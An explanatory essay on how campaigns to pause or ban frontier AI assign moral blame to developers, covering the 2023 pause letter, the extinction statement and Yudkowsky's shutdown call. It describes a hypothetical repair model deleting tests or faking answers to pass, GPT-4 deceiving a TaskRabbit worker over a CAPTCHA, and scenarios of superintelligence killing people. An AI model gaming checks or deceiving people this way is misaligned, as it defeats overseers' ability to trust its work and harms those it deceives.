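# How campaigns to pause or ban frontier AI assign blame to its developers

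## What the campaigns demand and what it takes to blame a developer

Since 2023 a loose movement of activists, researchers and public figures has tried to stop a few companies from building ever more capable artificial intelligence. These frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The movement has written open letters and draft treaties, marched, blocked office doors and argued in court. Its members start from the technical claim that nobody knows how to make such systems reliably do what people want. They add the moral claim that anyone who understands this and keeps building the systems is wronging everyone else.

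The second claim does not follow from the first alone, because engineers often leave problems unsolved without anyone accusing them of a crime. Whether this problem justifies an accusation depends on what the problem is, what the developers could do about it, and what blame requires.

### Misalignment

An AI system is misaligned, or unaligned, when it pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because of how developers make these systems. A conventional program consists of instructions that somebody wrote, and a programmer can read them to find out why it did something. A large AI model is a network of billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand. Developers choose the data, the tasks and the scoring rule, and an automatic procedure then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the score.

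Suppose a company wants a model that repairs faulty software. It gives the model broken programs, each with a set of automatic tests, and scores an attempt as a success when all the tests pass. The model can succeed by fixing the fault, deleting the tests, or writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. All three earn the same score, so training may strengthen any of them. If the company notices the deleted tests and adds a penalty, the deletions may stop, but the company still won't know whether the model has learned to repair software or to cheat in some way its checks miss. More testing helps, but testers only see behaviour in the situations they thought to set up. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a network, but they cannot yet inspect it and predict, let alone guarantee, what the model will do in situations it has never met.

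A repair tool that cheats is a nuisance, but the campaigners fear the same gap between what developers wanted and what they got in systems that act on their own and outperform the people who would have to correct them. The first open letter in the series, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), describes AI systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025) hold in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that a morally acceptable course of AI development should avoid creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity.

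### Four ways to stop

"Stop" covers several demands, and different people would have to meet them.

A pause is a halt to frontier training for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Frontier training means training a model that its developer intends to be more capable than any in existence. Any developer can pause on its own at any time. The 2023 letter asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that AI research in general, and systems already on the market, could continue.

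A conditional pause is a developer's public promise to stop frontier training if every other major developer credibly does the same. One chief executive can make that promise alone, but the pause itself requires all the major developers to stop and some way to verify that they have. Campaigners designed the demand to answer developers' argument that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival.

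A moratorium or prohibition is a halt by law or treaty that either has no end date or has conditions for lifting it, and only governments can impose one. A single government can bind the companies within its reach, but binding the rest takes an agreement between states. A permanent ban is a prohibition with no conditions for lifting it. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2025, calls for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence, AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. Someone who expects that consensus never to come could fairly call this a permanent ban.

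A company is responsible only for what is in its power. Campaigners can sensibly accuse a developer of refusing to pause, refusing to make the conditional promise, or lobbying against a treaty, but not of failing to enact one.

### What blame requires

Causing something and being to blame for it are different. Someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect: in this example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, he caused the explosion and may still deserve no blame. Most accounts of responsibility share three requirements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012): a causal connection between the person and the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act. With excuses and justifications listed separately, a developer is culpable for a risk when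 four things hold:

1. It brought the risk about by choice.
2. It knew of the risk, or should have known.
3. It could have done otherwise.
4. It has no adequate justification or excuse.

A choice is hard to attribute when many people are involved. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and inadequate follow-up of accident reports. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it also arises with frontier models because a great many people work on each one. One solution is to blame the company itself. *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, a paper that uses the oil company BP as its example, treats a structured group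 as an appropriate target for blame if the group can understand moral reasons and act on them. A company with a board, a written safety policy and executives who approve training runs seems to be such a group.

A deeper difficulty is what Matthias in 2004 called the "responsibility gap". The less people can control what a complex machine does, he argued, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. Applied to misaligned AI, this would mean that developers deserve less blame the less they control their systems. Campaigners respond by focusing on the developers' earlier decisions. Although nobody at the repair-tool company decided that the model should fake a particular repair, people did decide to train it and sell it, with a fair idea of what the tests could and could not show.

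On the usual view, ignorance doesn't excuse someone who is to blame for being ignorant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre and starts the treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse, but on this view he loses it if he threw away the operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls such a lapse a "benighting act". Likewise, a developer that cuts its safety tests short to meet a release date cannot plead ignorance of what the tests would have found.

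Philosophers disagree about how exact the foresight has to be. Some want the agent to have believed that an event of just this kind could follow, while others require only a belief that the act might hurt someone. The campaigners need the looser standard, since they cannot say in detail how a misaligned system would do its damage. *Responsibility beyond Control* (van de Poel and Sand, 2023) points out that people may be unable to discover some risks of new technologies, including AI, before those risks materialise. This point helps a developer defend itself when the harm was a surprise, but much less when the developer had described the danger in public. The 2023 letter's organisers took care to add that top AI labs acknowledge the risks.

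The harder case is the sincere optimist, a chief executive who knows the dangers but believes that building is, all things considered, right. Some philosophers hold that blame requires a belief that one is acting wrongly, which he lacks. Others think it is enough that he is aware of the features that make the act wrong, such as the serious harm it risks to others, whatever moral weight he gives them. Zimmerman and Rosen take the stricter view and argue that ignorance of one's wrongdoing is culpable only if it results from an earlier wrong that one committed knowingly. Their standard would rule out much everyday blame as well as the case against AI companies, which is a reason to suspect that it is too strict. A campaigner who wants to blame the sincere optimist still has to reject it.

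Developers could do otherwise in the plain sense that a company can decline to start a training run, but declining may not change the outcome if its rivals press on. Björnsson's example of a lake tests how much that matters. Three people, unaware of one another, each pour a dose of some substance into a lake, and two doses are enough to poison it. None of them could have saved the lake by holding back. Van de Poel and Sand are nonetheless inclined to hold all three equally responsible. They suggest that a person has enough control if there is at least one scenario in which his act makes the difference, though they concede that this test may be too weak. Unlike the polluters, the AI companies know about each other, so they could agree to stop, but each can also see that the others have not stopped.

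In 1969, Frankfurt questioned whether people must have been able to do otherwise to be responsible for what they did. In his example, Jones decides on his own to do something, while Black stands by, ready to make him do it if he wavers. Black never has to intervene, so Jones seems responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. Critics still argue over whether the example works. If it does, a company that wants to build frontier AI cannot excuse itself by pointing to pressures that would have made it build anyway.

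A developer who admits everything so far can still offer an excuse or a justification. Someone who offers an excuse concedes that the act was wrong but denies being to blame for it, while someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong. Surgery is the standard example of a justification. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, following the reporter who drafted the rule on recklessness, uses it to show that creating even a substantial risk need not be reckless if the purpose is proper. Developers who point to cures and prosperity are claiming a proper purpose. But a surgeon normally has the patient's consent, and the patient who runs the risk also stands to gain.

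### Degrees of fault, and blame before any harm

People usually describe degrees of fault in terms from criminal law. Under the *Model Penal Code*, an American template for state legislation, someone acts purposely when he consciously aims at the result, and knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if he should have been aware of such a risk but was not. Recklessness and negligence also require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would act in his situation.

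If the company sold the repair tool to hospitals and nobody had ever checked whether it faked repairs, the company would be negligent. If staff had seen it faking repairs and the company sold it anyway, that would look like recklessness. Intent would mean that the company wanted the hospitals' software to fail. *On the Anatomy of Health-related Actions*, which draws the same distinctions in moral terms, also includes a blameless case, in which the person neither knew of the risk nor should have known.

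Recklessness best fits what the campaigners allege, since it requires awareness of a danger but not a wish to hurt anyone. However, the more candidly a developer writes about what its models might do, the more evidence of awareness it gives its accusers, while a developer that never looked for dangers might be accused only of negligence.

The hospital examples so far have involved a faulty product, but the catastrophe that the campaigners mainly fear has not happened. They are mostly blaming companies for imposing risk rather than for doing harm. *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises Feinberg's analysis of fault, in which a person is normally liable for a harm only if their act caused it, they were at fault in making harm inappropriately likely, and the harm that came matches the harm they made likely. Before a disaster, only the second condition can be met. But the Stanford Encyclopedia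 of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* records Zimmerman's view that consequences, even foreseen ones, add nothing to the blame a person earns by deciding to do wrong. On that view, a drunk driver who gets home safely is as blameworthy as one who kills a pedestrian. Many people find that hard to accept, but they can still blame the lucky driver for exposing others to a serious risk of harm, which can be a wrong, and sometimes a crime, even if no harm follows.

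Smith (2024) writes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers think people have a right not to be endangered by others, but that attempts to define this right run into notorious puzzles. The most obvious is that nearly everything anyone does puts somebody at some risk, so a right against all risk would forbid driving to the shops. Weighing total benefits against total harms would permit driving, but it would also let a company endanger people who get little of the benefit and were never asked. Campaigners think their strongest objection is the lack of consent. The 2023 letter says such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But lack of consent is not enough to condemn frontier training, because drivers do not ask pedestrians for consent either. If anything separates frontier training from driving, it is the size of the risk.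 Campaigners and their opponents dispute that size, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe near zero will see no endangerment that calls for consent.

### Blame as part of a campaign

Campaigners also blame for a purpose. In 1930 the philosopher Moritz Schlick argued that asking who is responsible is just asking where to apply pressure so that people behave better in future. R. Jay Wallace objected that blame is a response to what a particular person has already done wrong, and critics of views like Schlick's add that such views could justify blaming innocent people when doing so is effective. The last objection is relevant to protest movements, which have reasons to pick a target that is visible and close by.

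Sociologists divide such messages into three parts, using a scheme that Snow and Benford proposed in 1988. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviewed the research that followed. Diagnostic framing identifies the problem and who is to blame for it, prognostic framing sets out what to do, and motivational framing gives people a reason to act now. The parts constrain one another, so activists who blame a company's conduct will tend to ask the company to change, while those who blame a race between companies will look to a treaty. Movements also disagree internally over the diagnosis. Benford found that nuclear disarmament groups in the 1980s split bitterly over whether to blame runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, or one or both superpowers. He also found that dwelling on the threat's severity and urgency left activists less confident of achieving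 anything, and that they compensated by appealing to duty.

The earlier dispute over runaway technology continues in the AI campaigns. Critics say that describing misaligned systems as "going rogue" blames the machine and so excuses the companies that built and released it. Campaigners answer that describing systems this way blames the companies, because they kept building systems they knew they could not control.

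Seven cases show the argument in use:

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter asking all AI labs for a six-month pause.
- From March 2023: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI risk, and others call for a shutdown of frontier training altogether.
- 2025: PauseAI, a protest group, accuses Google DeepMind of breaking its safety promises.
- From late 2024: members of Stop AI, a direct-action group, blockade OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, and a trial follows.
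- October 2025: the Statement on Superintelligence appears, with its demand for a prohibition.
- 2026: marchers ask the chief executives of frontier developers to commit to a conditional pause.
- Second half of 2026: campaigners use break-ins by AI systems as evidence against the companies that built them.

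## The March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking the companies building such systems to pause training anything stronger. The institute, a nonprofit founded in 2014, works on the dangers of AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Its staff drafted the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories took no part in the drafting, according to the FAQ the institute published on 31 March, and some disagreed with parts of the text.

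### What the institute asked for

The Future of Life Institute addressed its request to "all AI labs". Taken literally, that includes university groups and start-ups with no prospect of building anything stronger than GPT-4. The institute said in the FAQ that it meant "a very small pool of actors", but it did not list them. OpenAI is the only company named in the body of the letter, where the institute quotes it with approval. OpenAI had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to get independent reviews before training new systems and agree to limit how fast they add computing power. The institute replied, "We agree. That point is now." This passage puts more pressure on a company than any other in the letter, because OpenAI had already accepted the principle and could dispute only the date.

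Critics objected to the letter's use of GPT-4 as the threshold. *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, on spinellis.gr, argued that OpenAI seemed to have the strongest model, so a halt above that level would have held it back while its rivals caught up. It added that many of those rivals employed people who had signed. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethical scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run but gave no figure, so a company could train a large new model and claim to have respected the request.

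During the pause, AI labs and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, checked by outside auditors, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This would hold developers to the standard of proof that prosecutors must meet in a criminal trial. Since nobody can yet inspect a network and guarantee what it will do, six months looks far too short. The institute partly conceded this, saying that its main hope was to get the racing companies to coordinate and that the letter's wider reforms "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It told people who feared that other countries would overtake the leaders that six months was not long enough to catch up. A pause short enough to protect the leading companies' position was therefore also too short to solve the problem that prompted it. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

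If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the institute wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium", but it set no deadline for this. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", so it never clearly asked any company to stop alone. A developer that kept training could point out that the other key actors had not agreed to pause and claim, with some justification, that it had not refused any request.

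### How much blame the letter supports

The letter's harshest passage describes the labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to develop "digital minds" that their creators cannot understand, predict or reliably control. This sounds like an accusation of recklessness, but whether it is one depends on how much of the letter bears on the four conditions for blame: a developer chose to create the risk, knew of it, could have done otherwise and has no adequate excuse or justification.

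The institute gives the most support to its claim that developers know the risks. It wrote that top AI labs acknowledge "profound risks to society and humanity", and cited two press items in a footnote. In one, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he was "a little bit scared" of the technology. In the other, Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, urged caution. Two press items about two companies are thin evidence for what "top AI labs" believe, and Altman could be a little scared and still think the risk small. The institute put better evidence in the FAQ. OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-4 described how testers could prompt the model into tricking a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, into solving a CAPTCHA for it. OpenAI could hardly claim not to know about this behavior, since it had documented it.

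The letter is ambiguous about how much choice AI companies have. Companies "develop and deploy" systems deliberately, over months, with budgets and approvals. But describing them as "locked in" a race that is "out of control" makes it sound as if events are happening to them.

As evidence that stopping is possible, the institute said that society had "hit pause" on human cloning, changes to the heritable human genome, research that makes pathogens more dangerous, and eugenics. These cases suggest that societies can restrain a technology, but they don't show that OpenAI could have done so in April 2023. The FAQ contains a closer precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, though most of the scientists involved were academics without a product to sell. They had halted certain experiments because of the hazards, and at the conference they and government experts agreed on rules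 for resuming.

The letter is weakest on excuses and justifications. Nobody in the campaign denied that AI could do good. Max Tegmark, a physicist and the president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote in the institute's statement to the US Senate that AI promises "remarkable benefits" in healthcare and science. A developer who points to those benefits is therefore citing something its accusers accept. The institute answers with the rule that powerful systems should be built only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Anyone who accepts this rule will conclude that the companies had no justification, since they plainly lacked that confidence. But the letter doesn't argue for the rule, and someone who thinks that delay also causes deaths will want an argument.

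The institute gave the companies an excuse in its FAQ, writing that they "themselves would like a pause, but might feel competitive pressure" to continue. This is a very mild accusation. Perhaps the institute wanted to make agreement easy, since a chief executive has less reason to fight critics who say he secretly agrees with them than critics who call him a menace.

The letter also cites no particular misdeed. *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023), published on 29 March as the letter made news, described technology companies gradually reducing their ethics staff while they raced for the lead. Each such cut is a decision that someone approved on a particular date, but the institute cited nothing of the kind. Its one remark about who is in charge is that society must not delegate decisions about AI to "unelected tech leaders". That is a complaint about legitimacy,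 and it would apply equally to a company that took every precaution.

### The machine-agency critique

Mitchell's criticism stood out because the Future of Life Institute had cited her work as evidence of risk. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she wrote in 2021 with Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major, warns about large language models, the programs behind chatbots. On 31 March 2023 the four published a reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded.

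The four began by writing that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". When someone calls such a system a "powerful digital mind", readers come to believe that a sentient being is behind the text. They then trust its output too much and assign responsibility to the wrong party. The core of the machine-agency critique is the four's insistence that "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

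The four applied the same point to the AI race. The institute had looked forward to giving society a chance to "adapt" and had asked for institutions to cope with the disruption "that AI will cause". They thought this treated the plans of a few privileged people as inevitable and left the public to choose only the speed. They described the race instead as "a set of decisions driven by the profit motive".

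The disagreement over wording reflects a disagreement over which harms count. The four listed the exploitation of workers and the "massive data theft" behind the products, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands, and said the letter addressed none of them. They wanted laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for their products' output. They agreed with the institute that synthetic media should be labelled and that unelected tech leaders should not be making the decisions. But they also opposed leaving the decisions to academics with ties to Silicon Valley, and wanted a say for the people affected, such as artists, gig workers and the workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output.

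The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were more interested in whom the letter would help. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil, they answered each of the letter's rhetorical questions with a present harm. In response to the institute's fear of floods of machine-made propaganda, they pointed out that disinformation is harder to distribute than to write, and worried more about people trusting careless output. The news site CNET had drafted 77 financial articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41. When they turned to the institute's question about automating all the jobs, they brought up artists whose work companies had used without payment, and workers paid less than two dollars an hour to filter toxic text for ChatGPT. Instead of losing control of civilisation, they worried about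 attackers hijacking AI assistants to leak personal data or shut down systems, which was already possible with the models on sale.

They called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that advertises its target. The institute had cited OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. In their view, this took OpenAI's marketing at face value and made the company look like a maker of "otherworldly tools". It also gave OpenAI a reason for secrecy, because a firm that says its model is too dangerous to describe can avoid outside scrutiny while sounding responsible. They added that a pause would do nothing about models already in use. They also doubted that it could work, since language models were far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the know-how had spread, and a compressed version of one of Meta's models already ran on a laptop.

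Much of this is compatible with the campaigners' case. A company can underpay its moderators and also endanger the public, and the institute said in the FAQ that concern about present and future harms is "not mutually exclusive". The laptop example shows that older capabilities spread quickly, but it does not show that many organisations can train a model beyond the frontier, which was the only training the institute wanted to stop. The charge of hype was also easier to make in 2023 than after the AI break-ins of 2026. The point about responsibility remains, and it would hold even if every fear in the letter were well founded, because someone who believes that an AI system could kill millions of people still has to be able to say who would be responsible.

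### The campaigners' answer

Campaigners reply that a builder is more to blame for what his product does if he releases it without being able to control it. Suppose a man breeds tigers in a suburb and truthfully tells his neighbours that nobody can predict what the tigers will do. The neighbours won't accept this as an excuse, because it is the reason he shouldn't keep tigers there. If one gets out and mauls a child, everyone will agree that he never ordered the attack, but they will still blame him for his decision to breed tigers.

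People around the letter came to argue that humans should be held responsible for the harm AI does. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, one of the best-known signatories, asked in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) for an AI policy that "holds human beings responsible", and for creators to answer for the harms they cause. In Albergotti's interview *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (2023), Tegmark wanted the law to make clear that a company is liable if its AI system kills a lot of people. He also rejected the idea that superintelligence is inevitable and said that humans were still in charge, a claim the Stochastic Parrots researchers could also have endorsed.

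This answer works only if the developers know that their systems are dangerous and critics keep attention on the developers. If critics say only that the systems are out of control, a listener may call for someone to stop the systems and forget who built them.

The answer also doesn't match what the institute asked for. It is about releasing a dangerous product, whereas the letter would have stopped the training of new models and left GPT-4 on sale. Campaigners can argue that a developer already takes a risk by training a system it may not be able to contain, but that is a further claim. The critics also held developers responsible, but mainly for the output of products that people were already using.

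### Decisions or a process without authors

Whether the critics read the letter fairly can be checked against its wording.

| Wording in the letter | Who acts |
|---|---|
| Planning and management "is not happening" | Nobody |
| Labs "locked in an out-of-control race" | The labs, but as captives of the race |
| "Should we develop nonhuman minds" | Everyone |
| Decisions "delegated to unelected tech leaders" | Tech leaders, with society's permission |
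| Disruptions "that AI will cause" | The technology |
| "we call on all AI labs to immediately pause" | The labs |

The critics are right about most of the diagnosis. The "we" in the rhetorical questions is especially odd, because a few companies, not the letter's readers, were developing nonhuman minds. But the demand for a pause makes sense only if the labs are making decisions, since nobody can ask a process to pause. The institute also asked for "liability for AI-caused harm", which describes AI as the cause but would still make a person or company pay. In Benford and Snow's terms, the diagnosis blames a race, but the remedy is addressed to the companies taking part in it.

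The choice between "race" and "profit motive" also matters for blame. Both explain why companies keep going, but a race is outside pressure, which can excuse them, while a wish for profit is their own reason for acting and does not excuse them.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

The tiger argument depends on developers knowing that their systems could be dangerous, and the heads of three frontier developers gave much better evidence of that than two press items on 30 May 2023. Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the *Statement on AI Risk* from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Its single sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Meta's leaders had not signed, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The center confirmed signatures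 by email or personal contact, a precaution that the March letter had shown to be necessary.

The statement does not say who is creating the risk or who should mitigate it, and it does not call on anyone to stop anything. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a long list of proposed interventions would have diluted the message. He called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their fears only in private. Few people at the leading labs had signed the March letter, and it is hard to imagine their chief executives signing a text that accused them of something.

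The machine-agency critique therefore fits the May statement better than it fits the letter. Vice joked in the headline of *AI CEOs Say AI Poses 'Risk of Extinction'* that the executives were hunting for whoever was responsible. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) made the point seriously, arguing that the history of technology suggests that the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

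But the executives had signed a warning that blamed no one, which made it easy for others to assign blame. PC Gamer's *AI industry begs someone to please stop the AI industry* asked why the executives did not "just stop" if they believed their work threatened humanity with extinction. Campaigners soon used the admission against them. In September 2023 Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said that AI corporations were "recklessly rushing" to build more powerful systems even though they "acknowledge massive risks". The press release quoting him linked to Roose's report on the May signatures. Commentators have continued the argument. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* emphasizes that the executives signed voluntarily.

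Because of their signatures, none of the three could claim after 30 May 2023 that he had never thought of AI causing extinction, or that he considered the idea too silly to discuss. But recklessness requires awareness of a substantial risk in one's own conduct, and the statement gives no probability and doesn't mention any company's next training run. A signatory might have thought the chance was tiny but worth attention because so much was at stake, or that the danger came from other people's systems. Bill McKibben, the environmental writer, signed the same sentence as Altman, and nobody takes his signature as a confession. Altman's is more damaging because he was in a position to order a halt at OpenAI.

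The executives could also reply that they had disclosed the danger and asked governments, which could bind everyone, to act. Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that month that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and had supported a licensing requirement for the largest models. He and two colleagues had proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is a fair answer to a charge of concealment, but it does not explain why the companies should keep training while they wait for the rules. To justify that, they need the argument from competition.

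### What came of the letter

The letter attracted signatures quickly at first. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 on 29 March, when OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had yet to comment. The Future of Life Institute had 27,565 by 5 May and more than 30,000 by September, but only 31,810 by August 2026. The early figures may be unreliable because people shared the letter before the institute was ready and pranksters added names without permission. The institute then tightened its checks, but vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

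No company paused because of the letter. Six months later, Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected companies to stop. He still considered the letter a success because it had made alarm about AI respectable, with Senate hearings and a British summit on AI safety to follow. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace of development, rather than a pause, in September 2026, more than three years after the letter.

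Tegmark gave a generous explanation for the companies' refusal to pause in 2023. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were "trapped in this race to the bottom", and he concluded that none of them could pause alone. This softens the accusation considerably, because if no company can pause alone, each can be blamed only for failing to seek an agreement with the others. Taken literally, the claim is false, since any company can decline to start a training run. Tegmark presumably meant that a company that declined would lose its lead without stopping anyone else. That may be a good reason to continue, but the leaders still had a choice.

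His colleague Aguirre was harsher that same day, describing the companies as "unable or unwilling" to say when or how a slowdown might happen. By adding "unwilling", he blamed them for a failure that "unable" alone would have excused. Tegmark also spoke more harshly to Albergotti that week. He compared the companies to drivers speeding towards a cliff in thick fog "because there's a lot of money right off the edge", many of them hoping to get there first and use the power they gained to stop everyone behind them.

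## Calls to shut down frontier training altogether

In March 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the letter calling for a six-month pause, called in TIME magazine for a worldwide, indefinite halt to large training runs, with no exceptions, "including for governments or militaries" (*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky 2023). He reasoned that AI researchers had needed more than sixty years to reach the systems of 2023, and that making a superhuman system safe could easily take half as long. He added that they would have to succeed on the first attempt, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it.

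Under Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, governments would shut down the large clusters of chips used to train models. They would also cap the computing power allowed for training, lower the cap as training methods improve, and track every chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Vice objected in *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* that he wanted people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the war his remedy might start. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader was alarmed that he wanted governments to commit to such strikes in advance, even though many people on the forum share his worries about AI.

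Yudkowsky made the full case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), written with Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit Yudkowsky co-founded. Two months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI policy researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, set out a treaty they thought could prevent that.

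### The argument in four steps

1. Developers grow AI systems through training and do not design them.
2. Developers therefore cannot specify what a system will aim at, or check what it does aim at.
3. A system far more capable than people, with aims that leave people out, would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues describe two ways this could happen: the system might kill people deliberately, to stop them building a rival to it, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.
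4. So whoever builds such a system kills everyone, whatever they intended.

The book's central sentence, which Ethics Unwrapped quotes in *AI Ethics*, applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet", but only if they build superintelligence with something like current techniques and understanding. So Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that nobody could ever build superintelligence safely.

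The argument depends on AI systems that pursue goals on their own, and companies have commercial reasons to build them. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out that companies want "AI employees" that can work as independently as human staff.

The argument is weakest between its second step and its third. If developers can't check a system's aims, those aims might be wrong, but it doesn't follow that they almost certainly are. For that conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further claim that few of the aims training might produce would let humans survive. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* states their conclusion more cautiously than the book's title does, calling loss of control the "default outcome" of building superhuman AI.

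### What the argument does to blame

Yudkowsky and Soares give AI companies' safety precautions almost no weight, because they think no team could build a superintelligence with present methods without causing a catastrophe. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that even the more cautious companies "are still reckless". Their example is Anthropic, which they accuse of changing its voluntary safety commitments at the last minute when it could not meet them.

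The fourth step also undermines the developers' argument from competition, which assumes it matters whether they or a less careful rival wins. If the careful company's superintelligence would kill everyone too, the company gains nothing by getting there first. It can still say that its own restraint would make no difference, like each polluter in the example of the poisoned lake. Scher and colleagues largely accept this, estimating that even if the whole United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. But Yudkowsky and Soares fault the companies for not doing something each could do by itself. They write that a company that believes it has to race "should be begging world leaders" to end the race.

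If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race* gives its authors' fullest answer to how far they are accusing particular people. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent. Bridge engineers, according to the piece, generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. If a bridge had a 10 to 25 percent chance of killing even one person, engineers would think building it "closer to a homicide" than to normal practice. Strictly, the phrase describes the bridge, but the authors plainly mean it for Amodei's industry.

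They have a more specific complaint about Amodei, who compared AI models in testimony to Congress to cars and airplanes, which can be lethal if designed badly. They credit him with admitting the danger, but call the comparison disingenuous coming from someone with his estimate of the risk. The six-month letter contained no such accusation about an individual's statement.

But in the same essay, they deny that "especially reckless people" are running the companies. They describe the executives' conduct as "normal human behavior" and give examples of clever people who harmed themselves, such as Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer killed by one of his own engines in 1930. They also describe how professions get used to danger. For more than two decades, anesthetists accepted a death rate more than a hundred times higher than today's because it seemed low compared with the complications of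 surgery.

None of this is an excuse. The paper also compares AI companies to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests, and to Boeing, whose managers knew about flaws in the 737 MAX's flight control system and played them down. Two crashes of the plane killed 346 people. Competition helps explain why Boeing's managers did this, but few people would excuse them because of it.

Another of their explanations does weaken the charge of recklessness. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that many executives who talk about extinction do not believe in it the way a person crossing a road believes in traffic. An executive who says "10 percent" on stage while expecting nothing to happen may be negligent rather than reckless. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that almost all the founders had seen the arguments before they started, and say they know this "because we spoke to many of them beforehand". Goertzel recalls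 in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that Yudkowsky visited his AI company in New York as early as 2000 to persuade it to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. Founders who heard such warnings and talked themselves out of them are more to blame than the man at the treadmill who threw away the booklet unread.

Scher and colleagues put more of the blame on the situation. They describe the people racing toward superintelligence, to the extent that they worry about catastrophe, as "stuck in a collective action problem". They direct their remedy at governments.

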